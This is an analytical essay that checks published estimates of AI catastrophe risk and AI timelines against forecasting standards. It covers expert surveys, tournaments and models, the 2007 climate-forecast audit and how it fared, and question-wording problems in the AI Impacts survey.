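# Auditing published estimates of AI risk and AI timelines against forecasting standards

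## The published estimates and the terms needed to judge them

Forecasts about advanced AI mostly take one of two forms. Some give the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, which is usually called p(doom). Others, called timelines, give a date by which AI will reach a stated level of ability. Survey teams, forecasting organisations, AI companies and individual researchers all publish these forecasts.

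Published estimates of AI risk differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) treats his remark as the moment the term "P(doom)" went mainstream. A few months earlier, a standing panel of AI experts had given a median estimate of 2% for AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because if AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate therefore has to give the panel's event a probability of at least 10%, and presumably somewhat more, since many catastrophes would not kill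 everyone.

Estimated dates vary just as widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The expert panel gave only a 25% chance that AI meeting a somewhat lower standard would arrive before 2039.

Nobody can yet check any of these against the event itself. How, then, could anyone tell which forecasters did the better job?

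### Where the numbers come from

It helps to start with the method, because different methods go wrong in different ways.

Expert surveys put one question to many specialists and report the middle answer. The panel above is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, questions every month. It also asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work. In the spring 2026 wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, supposing that it does, a median year of 2050. The supposition matters. Multiply through by 80% and the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%; the year at which the odds become even slips to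 the late 2050s. (This interpolates between the panel's published quartiles and treats several medians as if one person had given them all, so it is only rough.)

The AI Impacts survey of people who publish AI research is larger. Its 2023 round produced a median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

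Expert surveys can also produce very different estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reproduces results from a team at MIT and the University of Queensland whose experts gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% on their own question about a catastrophe by 2030. The two teams asked about different events, which may explain most of the difference, but a reader who sees only one of the estimates in a headline has no way of knowing this.

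In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions, some of which resolve soon enough to score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also asked them to try to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions.

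Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone who wants to contribute, and they update the combined forecast continuously. On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. At some point after mid-May 2026, their combined median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, argue for a probability at each one, and multiply the probabilities. In the best-known example, a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to above 10% in 2022.

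Quantitative models turn measured trends into dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was an influential early one. The most closely watched now is probably the AI Futures Model, from a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. One of its milestones is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model originally used the length of coding tasks AI can complete to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would need, with an allowance for better algorithms. They now prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how long "uplift minus one" takes to double and extend that trend to the level they associate with an automated coder.

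The group's forecasts change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. This is a more advanced milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters reached the 2027 forecast by judgment after looking at several models, whose estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

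Personal statements get the most attention and come with the least explanation of how they were reached. Scribner lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found the field. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone offering such numbers "is really just making a wild guess". The meaning of an estimate can also change when others repeat it. Scribner describes the 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which could fall well short of extinction, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

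The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, uses a newer method that fits none of these types. It asks four leading AI models questions about catastrophes and takes the median of their answers.

| Type of estimate | Example | Event | Headline number | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | LEAP experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
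| Expert survey | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2050 | 2% | May–June 2026 |
| Tournament | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | June–October 2022 |
| Platform | Metaculus | First general AI system | 8 November 2030 | 2026, after mid-May |
| Chain of probabilities | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Above 10% | May 2022 |
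| Quantitative model, plus judgment | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
| Personal statement | Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% | September 2026 |
| AI forecasters | AIRO | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2050 | 6% | 10 September 2026 |

The number column can't be used to rank forecasters from optimist to pessimist, because hardly any two rows concern the same event. The closest to a matched pair are LEAP's 2%, from human experts, and AIRO's 6%, from four AI models whose individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The same organisation asked both groups similar questions a few months apart.

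Some of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes the LEAP experts' answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 5% if progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. So a person who shared the AI Futures Project's dates, but otherwise thought like the median expert, would give an estimate near 5%, still well below Hubinger's. The remaining gap has to come from beliefs about what very capable AI would do.

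### What the numbers mean and how to grade them

All the catastrophe figures in the table are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something will happen and aren't calculated from how often it has happened. Someone who puts 10% on rain tomorrow should be equally happy with a prize if it rains or the same prize if they draw the one red ball from a bag of ten.

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 3 of a rocket's last 60 launches failed, the base rate of failure is 5%, which is a sensible starting point for estimating the risk of the next launch. There is no obvious set of comparable past cases for extinction caused by AI.

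"Median forecast" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Across a group, it is the middle answer. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 90%, the median is 1%, while the mean is about 19% because of the one very high answer. For one person forecasting a date, it is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. LEAP's 2050 is a median in both senses. It is the middle answer among experts who each gave an even-odds year, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the even-odds year is later.

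Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days that got a 70% forecast. Assessing calibration requires many forecasts, because a single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

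Scoring rules deal with that problem by using a formula to grade a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better: a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ but announces $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. The slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest when $p=q$.

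The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards honesty, but the two rules treat very small probabilities quite differently. Suppose a disaster strikes after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The choice of rule seldom matters much for ordinary questions, but for catastrophes it can determine whether a hundredfold disagreement is visible in the scores.

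### Process standards and outcome checks

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades studying expert prediction. Harford summarizes his remedy for vague punditry in two steps: tie the forecast to something objective, then set a deadline and wait. After the deadline, an outcome check compares the forecast with what happened. A process standard is a rule about how to make a forecast, such as defining the event, starting from a base rate, or publishing the inputs. An outsider can check whether a forecast meets it before anyone knows the outcome.

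When outcomes arrive soon, comparing forecasts with them is one of the best ways to judge the forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. Some timelines can soon be checked the same way. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast has about a year to run, and its model has already failed one check. In August, even the model's most aggressive version assigned a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Based on estimates from the independent evaluator METR, Lifland and colleagues now think this has happened, and they say the model was wrong.

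A forecast for 2100 is another matter. The obvious difficulty is the wait, and if the event is extinction then nobody will be around to do the scoring. (Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The forecast is 1%, and the people who made it will never lose a point for having gone too low.)

Even if the deadline were near, the outcome can be weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2036 a 10% probability, another gives it 1%, and none occurs by then. The first had put 90% on that outcome and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the second by about 52 to 48. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 32 independent questions like this, all ending without a catastrophe, and we can observe only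 one future.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that short-range results could stand in for long-range ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The sample is small and includes several questions on topics like the price of hydrogen, so this doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant, but nobody can yet use that skill to choose between the 6% and 1% estimates.

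Forecasts of smaller disasters may eventually help in judging forecasts of larger ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. People could survive such an event and check the forecast. But applying the result to forecasts of an event that kills a tenth of humanity would still take an argument, and that argument would itself be a forecast.

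Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For now, anyone judging an estimate for 2100 has to rely mainly on process standards.

Judging forecasts by their process carries its own risk, because people can follow a careful procedure and still reach a bad answer. The tournament's superforecasters had clear questions, a proven record and months of structured argument, yet they gave only a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Domain experts gave 8.6%, which was better but still not good. A process standard therefore needs evidence, from fields where outcomes are known, that forecasters who follow it are more accurate than those who don't.

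## Forecasting standards and the climate audit that tested them

Researchers can test a process standard by forecasting the same thing with and without it and comparing the accuracy of the results. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School spent decades collecting such tests and turning them into a checklist. In 2007 he and Kesten Green, then at Monash University, used the checklist to audit the United Nations climate panel's temperature forecasts and scored them very poorly. Almost two decades of temperatures have come in since, so we can now check the audit as well as the forecasts.

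### Armstrong's principles

Managers often can't judge whether a forecast is any good, but they can find out how the forecasters made it and ask whether the procedure was reasonable. To help them do so, *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2001) sets out 139 principles in 16 categories, from formulating the problem to using the forecast. Nearly all apply only in certain situations, so no forecaster would need the whole list at once.

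Armstrong took most of the principles from a handbook he edited. Forty forecasting researchers contributed to the handbook, and another 123 reviewed it. He then spent three years collecting criticism of the list of principles. Twenty experts reviewed it carefully, audiences at five academic conferences heard versions of it, and the full text was posted on a website with a request for comments.

Armstrong also labelled each principle with the strength of its evidence. "Common sense" means that he found it difficult to imagine things being otherwise, and "received wisdom" means that the vast majority of experts agree. Neither label requires anyone to have run an experiment. The principle that forecasts should be independent of politics rests on common sense. So does the advice to avoid biased sources of data, for which he lists no source of evidence. Other principles have strong evidence behind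 them. Asking first whether something can be forecast is one, because researchers have been showing since 1933 that forecasters can't beat the stock market. Splitting a problem into parts is another, though the evidence is strong only under certain conditions.

By 2007 the list had grown to 140. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, count 31 of these (22%) as strongly supported by empirical evidence. The others have weaker support or rest on common sense and received wisdom, and they stay on the list unless someone finds evidence against them. These 109 can still be right, since a rule such as avoiding biased data doesn't need a controlled trial to justify it. But a count of violations combines rules based on experimental findings with rules based on common sense, and the total doesn't show how many violations were of each kind.

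Few forecasters seem to have followed the principles, even when they agreed with them. Armstrong surveyed business forecasters in 1997 and academics in 1998, and both groups endorsed the vast majority of the principles but reported that hardly anyone practised them. The typical forecasting textbook mentioned only 19% of the principles when the list came out, according to *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2017), so a climate scientist who had never heard of them would not have been unusual.

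Armstrong and Green defend checklists with an example from surgery. After hospitals in eight cities adopted a 19-item checklist, the death rate in the month after an operation fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. That study tested a whole checklist, but the forecasting experiments mostly test one piece of advice at a time, so they can't show how well a total score predicts accuracy.

### What Tetlock's tournaments add

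Green and Armstrong rely heavily on Philip Tetlock's first large study. Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 forecasts from them. The experts barely outperformed non-experts, if they did at all, and neither group did well compared with simple rules. Green and Armstrong conclude that unaided expert judgment has no value when a situation is complex and uncertain. They make an exception for experts who get plenty of clear feedback about their accuracy, as weather forecasters do when they predict the next five days.

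A later tournament had more encouraging results. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, had teams compete to predict political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won so decisively that the agency dropped the other teams for the later years. *Better forecasting* explains that the team pooled many people's forecasts, gave extra weight to the best forecasters, and used an algorithm to "extremise" the result by pushing the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%.

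Together, the two tournaments suggest that how people organise their judgment matters a great deal, at least on questions that resolve soon enough to show who the best forecasters are.

### The Golden Rule and its critics

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, summarize their advice as "be conservative". They first took this to mean predicting less change when uncertainty is high, but dropped that definition because it led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade and investment, lowering the forecast of its growth goes against what economists know. They settled on calling a forecast conservative if it is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past, even when that knowledge points to a big change.

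From this rule they derive 28 guidelines. They looked for papers that compared forecasts made with and without each one, and found 105, of which 102 came out in favour. Their headline result is that ignoring a single guideline raises forecast error by more than two-fifths on average. The evidence is much thicker for some guidelines than for others, as a selection shows:

| Guideline | Papers on whether it helps | Papers that measure how much | Average cut in error |
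|---|---|---|---|
| Combine independent forecasts from judges | 18 | 10 | 15% |
| Use structured analogies (compare with similar past cases) | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| Avoid unstructured adjustments to forecasts | 4 | 1 | 64% |
| Modify the trend if the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Disclose everything needed for independent audits | 1 | 0 | – |
| Try alternative wordings and pretest questions | 0 | 0 | – |
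| Specify multiple hypotheses and methods | 0 | 0 | – |

Seven of the 28 guidelines have no comparative evidence. Of the 20 with a measured effect, ten rest on a single paper each. The headline average gives every guideline the same weight, so a 64% improvement from one paper counts as much as a 15% improvement from fourteen. Weighting by the number of papers lowers the penalty for ignoring a guideline to about a third, which is still large if the underlying studies are reliable.

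There is some reason for caution about those studies as a set. In their draft from the previous year, *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) reported that all 150 comparisons they had found supported the guidelines, and that they had found no study in which following one harmed accuracy. Even the published tally of 102 to 3 is more one-sided than one would expect from many small experiments, some of which should contradict the guidelines by chance. To their credit, the three wrote to ask the researchers they cited what the paper had missed, and 84% of those with working addresses replied.

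The journal printed the article with several commentaries. In one, *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) looked for cases where the rule fails. They used 998 monthly data series from a well-known forecasting competition to compare simple methods with ARIMA, a more elaborate family of statistical models. On series where the ranking of methods stayed steady over time, ARIMA beat some of the simpler methods by about 35%. In a second test, on gasoline prices, they gave every explanatory variable equal weight, as the rule recommends in some circumstances, and mostly got worse forecasts than with ordinary regression. They still accept the broad advice, but they call the evidence on many guidelines "slight" and the claimed error reductions "highly uncertain".

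Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) replied in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* that the first test supports the rule, because the method that did best overall satisfies most of the relevant guidelines. That method extends a recent trend but gradually flattens it. Fildes and Petropoulos had counted it as breaking the rule in one respect and keeping it in another. Forecasting specialists thus couldn't agree on whether a standard statistical method complied with a published checklist, which suggests that ratings of anything more complicated are likely to be disputed too.

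Two other commentaries bear more directly on forecasts of catastrophe. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, note the importance of highly improbable events. Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, calls for research on whether the principles should apply to probabilities and ranges as well as to single-number forecasts. Green and colleagues agree. The gap is serious here because every estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability, and the experiments behind the Golden Rule mostly measured the error of single-number forecasts.

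### The 2007 audit

Green and Armstrong define a forecasting audit by four tasks. The auditors examine all elements of the forecasting process. They judge it against principles that are supported by evidence, or that are self-evidently true and unchallenged by evidence. They rate the process on each principle, preferably using more than one independent rater. Then they disclose the audit, including who carried it out and what biases they might have. As far as Green and Armstrong knew, nobody had published a paper based on such an audit before.

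To choose which forecasts to audit, Green and Armstrong wrote to 240 experts with differing opinions on global warming and asked for the most credible source of long-term temperature forecasts. Of the 51 who sent useful replies, 31 named the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC prefers the term "projections", meaning what would happen under a given path of emissions. Green and Armstrong answer that a conditional forecast is still a forecast, which seems right.

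The report's temperature forecasts are in chapter 10, but Green and Armstrong audited chapter 8, which assesses the climate models that produced those forecasts, because it had the most useful information about the forecasting process. Each read the chapter before discussing it with the other, then spent about an hour scoring it from −2 (fails to comply) to +2 (complies). Their average scores were −1.37 and −1.35. They compared notes, averaged some of their differences, and set aside principles on which the chapter was too vague to rate.

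The auditors considered 127 of the 140 principles relevant but lacked the information to rate 38 of those, which left 89. They judged that the IPCC had violated 72 of the 89, 60 clearly and 12 apparently. They also checked the titles of the chapter's 788 references and found none with any apparent connection to research on forecasting methods.

They regarded four of the violations as fatal on their own:

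- The IPCC hadn't shown that anyone could forecast long-run temperature better than a no-change forecast, which simply assumes that things stay as they are. Green and Armstrong thought the uncertainty so great that attempts to improve on no change might well make matters worse.
- The models were complex. In a complex model, errors in the inputs and the relationships multiply, and outsiders have trouble spotting mistakes. As an example from climate, they cite a simple statistical model that beat eleven complicated ones at predicting the El Niño cycle over the next three months.
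- The modellers had adjusted their models to fit past data, and a good fit to the past says little about accuracy in the future.
- The chapter offered no evidence from out-of-sample tests, in which forecasters predict data that played no part in building the model. Green and Armstrong suggested withholding some years of the temperature record and having the models predict them.

They concluded from this that the IPCC's forecasts were scientists' opinions in mathematical form. Claims that the Earth will warm, they wrote, "have no more credence than saying that it will get colder". They recommended the no-change forecast instead because they thought current knowledge was too poor to support a useful long-term forecast, not because they believed the climate would stay the same.

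### A climate modeller's reply

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, answered in July 2007, when a version of the paper was already circulating. His post on the RealClimate blog, Schmidt (2007), *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, is a parody. He invents six "principles of cross-disciplinary acceptance", scores the auditors from −2 to +2 on each, and announces a "scientific" average of −1.66. The joke is that anyone can turn a subjective opinion into a number by this method. (The six scores he lists actually average −1.33, so the method didn't protect him from arithmetic errors either.)

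Besides the mockery, Schmidt makes a substantive objection about out-of-sample testing, which Green and Armstrong had given the lowest possible mark. He says modellers do a huge amount of it. They adjust their models mainly to match the present-day climate, then test them on conditions they weren't adjusted to match, such as the last ice age. They also forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before they occurred. Schmidt adds that the proposal to withhold part of the temperature record rests on a misunderstanding of the models. Hiding some past sales is a fair test of a sales forecaster who extends a line through them, but he says climate models base their projections on physics rather than on the history of temperature changes.

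He also complains that the auditors appeared to have talked to none of the world's roughly 20 climate modelling groups. This is a little unfair, since 70% of the people on their survey list were IPCC authors and reviewers. But the auditors asked where to find the best forecasts, not how anyone made them. Discussing the methods with modellers might have prevented the mistake about testing.

Part of Schmidt's reply is guilt by association. He objects to the journal, *Energy & Environment*, and to one of the sceptics the auditors relied on. He makes a stronger point almost in passing when he says that IPCC projections had already done better than a no-change forecast.

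### How the two forecasts fared

Nobody checked this claim systematically until 2020. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, first published between 1970 and 2001, with what happened afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. Schmidt is one of the four authors, so the evaluation is not independent, but they published their code and data.

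The comparison has two parts because a projection may fail if the model has the physics wrong or if the modellers assumed emissions that never occurred. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four had too much warming and three had too little. When the researchers compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the push that greenhouse gases and other factors give to the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The best-known miss, the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues, overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed more methane and other gases than the atmosphere received.

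Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a no-change forecast, the benchmark Green and Armstrong had recommended. A perfect projection scores 1, one that only matches the no-change forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection's error was roughly 31% as large as the no-change forecast's. On temperature, all 17 projections beat the no-change forecast, and the lowest score was 0.19, for a projection from 1971.

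The projections in the audited 2007 report scored 0.56. The plausible range for that score is wide, from 0.35 to 0.92, but entirely above zero. Hausfather and colleagues left the projections out of the main analysis because natural swings can hide or exaggerate a trend over a period as short as ten years.

We now have eight more years of data. Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations*, published in The Climate Brink in December 2025, covers the 23 models that accompanied the 2007 report. They match the warming since 1970 almost exactly, but much of that agreement is hindsight, because the modellers ran them in about 2004 and had the historical record of greenhouse gases and volcanoes up to 2000. The models did worse in the period since then, which is a fairer test. For trends that start after about 2002 to 2004, observed warming is above the range that covers 90% of the models.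 So the forecasts that Green and Armstrong considered no better than a prediction of cooling showed, if anything, too little warming. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably accounts for some of the recent acceleration in warming.

Older projections give a similar result over a longer period. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, the world has warmed by 0.23 °C per decade since 1984, while Hansen's three scenarios from 1988 projected 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15. The least accurate scenario is off by 0.12 °C per decade, compared with 0.23 for a no-change forecast. Spencer (2026), a longstanding critic of climate models, reports similar warming in *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, where two of the temperature records he uses show a rise of about 0.2 °C per decade.

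The record supports some of the auditors' general advice. They warned that forecasters tend to be overconfident, and the observations did leave the range of the 2007 models. They also warned that more complex models aren't necessarily more accurate. The newest generation of models, from around 2020, warms about 23% faster than the world has since 1970, because some of them respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. It does better than its predecessors on the past two decades, however. Several projections from the 1970s did well using very simple models, but those models included the physics of carbon dioxide, which a no-change forecast leaves out.

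### Blaming the auditors and blaming the checklist

Green and Armstrong's audit fell short of their own definition of one, which partly explains why forecasts that turned out reasonably well scored so badly. They were supposed to examine all elements of the forecasting process, but they rated one chapter of a long report. They wanted independent raters, but both had helped develop the rating software, so the closeness of their scores (−1.37 and −1.35) mostly shows that two colleagues read their own checklist the same way. They invited outsiders to contribute ratings, but nobody did. Their disclosure was good. They posted their ratings online, reported that they had received no funding, and marked 38 principles as impossible to rate instead of counting them as failures.

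Green and Armstrong's biggest mistake was to conclude from their audit that warming was no more likely than cooling. Even if they had been right about all 72 violations, the audit would have shown only that the IPCC hadn't justified its forecasts by the standards of forecasting research. A claim about the climate needs evidence about the climate. They didn't audit the no-change forecast, and they had no out-of-sample test showing that it worked for global temperature over several decades. By 2007 they could have checked both it and Hansen's 1988 projections against nearly twenty years of outcomes. They were right to demand that the models be tested against a no-change forecast, but they said which was likely to do better without running the test.

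More careful auditors would have avoided these errors, but they would still have had trouble with the checklist. Many of its items overlap. The 60 clear violations include failures to "compare track records of various forecasting methods", to "examine the value of alternative forecasting methods", to "compare reasonable methods" and to "compare forecasts generated by different methods", so a forecaster who leaves out one comparison can be marked down four times. Of the 60, 23 concern the evaluation of methods. The total of 72 out of 89 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it contains far fewer than 72 independent pieces of information. Other items, such as testing the client's understanding of the methods, may make a forecast more useful but can't make it more accurate.

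A harder problem is that advice which works in one field may not work in another. Green and Armstrong support no-change forecasts with a study of annual sales, in which such forecasts beat trend forecasts when the trend was very uncertain. Forecasting no change makes sense when the forecaster has only an uncertain trend to extend and little idea of what is driving it, but much less sense when a known cause is pushing in one direction and getting stronger. The 2015 version of the Golden Rule allows for this, since a forecast of large change counts as conservative if it fits what people know. Whether the no-change forecast was conservative in 2007 therefore depends on whether greenhouse physics counted as knowledge, which the two sides disagreed about. Armstrong and colleagues don't seem to have drawn this conclusion, and in the same 2015 article they cite the climate audit as an example of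 what happens when forecasters use invalid methods.

A single audit can't show that compliance is unrelated to accuracy, because a forecaster can break good rules and still do well. To learn something from a bad score, we need to know how often accurate and inaccurate forecasts each get one. Suppose 30% of accurate forecasts and 60% of inaccurate ones got bad scores. A bad score would then double the odds that a forecast was inaccurate, and someone who started at even odds would still give it a one-in-three chance of being accurate. These percentages are invented, because nobody has audited enough forecasts with known outcomes to measure the real ones.

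When an estimate of AI risk fails a standard, that is therefore a reason to trust it less, but not a reason to raise or lower it. A 10% chance of extinction reached by a poor process might be too high or too low. An auditor also can't treat the no-change forecast as a neutral default. A forecast that AI's abilities wouldn't change would have done even worse on FrontierMath than Todd's forecast, which was far too low. For catastrophe, the no-change forecast is that AI won't kill a large share of humanity because it hasn't so far. That may well be correct, but whether it is the conservative forecast depends on what we count as relevant knowledge about a technology that is changing this fast.

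## Whether the forecast event is defined

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if it specifies an event, a date, and resolution criteria that two strangers looking at the same facts would apply the same way. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, say that targets commonly need to be "well specified and unambiguously evaluable". The case for this standard is mostly logical, because nobody can measure the error of a forecast whose outcome is undefined. Armstrong and colleagues found no study measuring whether trying alternative wordings and pretesting questions reduces forecast error.

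Chess ratings gave forecasters a well-defined target. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Everyone accepted the rating scale, so there was little to argue about afterwards. Public warnings about AI are often much less precise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). The warning gives an event and a date, but "could" is consistent with any probability above zero.

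### Two dates from one survey

The AI Impacts survey is a fairer test of the field because its organisers prepared their questions carefully. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They offered each participant $50 and received 2,778 responses, 15% of those they contacted. They tested new questions in interviews and gave random subsets of respondents different wordings to see how much the wording affected answers.

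Some people worry about the response rate of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One commenter suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk had never opened the survey. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is a decent reply, but it can't rule out the problem. Even if the sample were skewed, that wouldn't explain why random groups of respondents gave very different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

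Two of those questions concern human-level AI. The first is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The second is about full automation of labor, meaning that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

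| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Merging the answers into a single curve takes judgment calls of its own, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.)

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, or at most a little later if combining the tasks takes extra work. Anyone who gives HLMI even odds by 2047 should give full automation roughly even odds by then too, but the respondents as a group gave it even odds only by 2116, 69 years later.

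Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That might account for a few years, but it could account for most of the gap only if respondents were very worried about disruption.

The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. This led them to consider the hardest cases, as "all occupations" requires. Respondents asked about "every task" without those earlier questions may picture typical tasks instead. If so, 2047 is roughly when they expect machines to be able to do most of what people do, and 2116 is roughly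 when they expect the last occupation to be automated. A survey could easily test this guess by asking some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date for HLMI.

Some respondents may also have pictured people actually losing their jobs, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues seem to have made this mistake in their RAND review, where they describe full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher spending a quarter of an hour on a survey could make the same mistake at least as easily as a team writing a long review.

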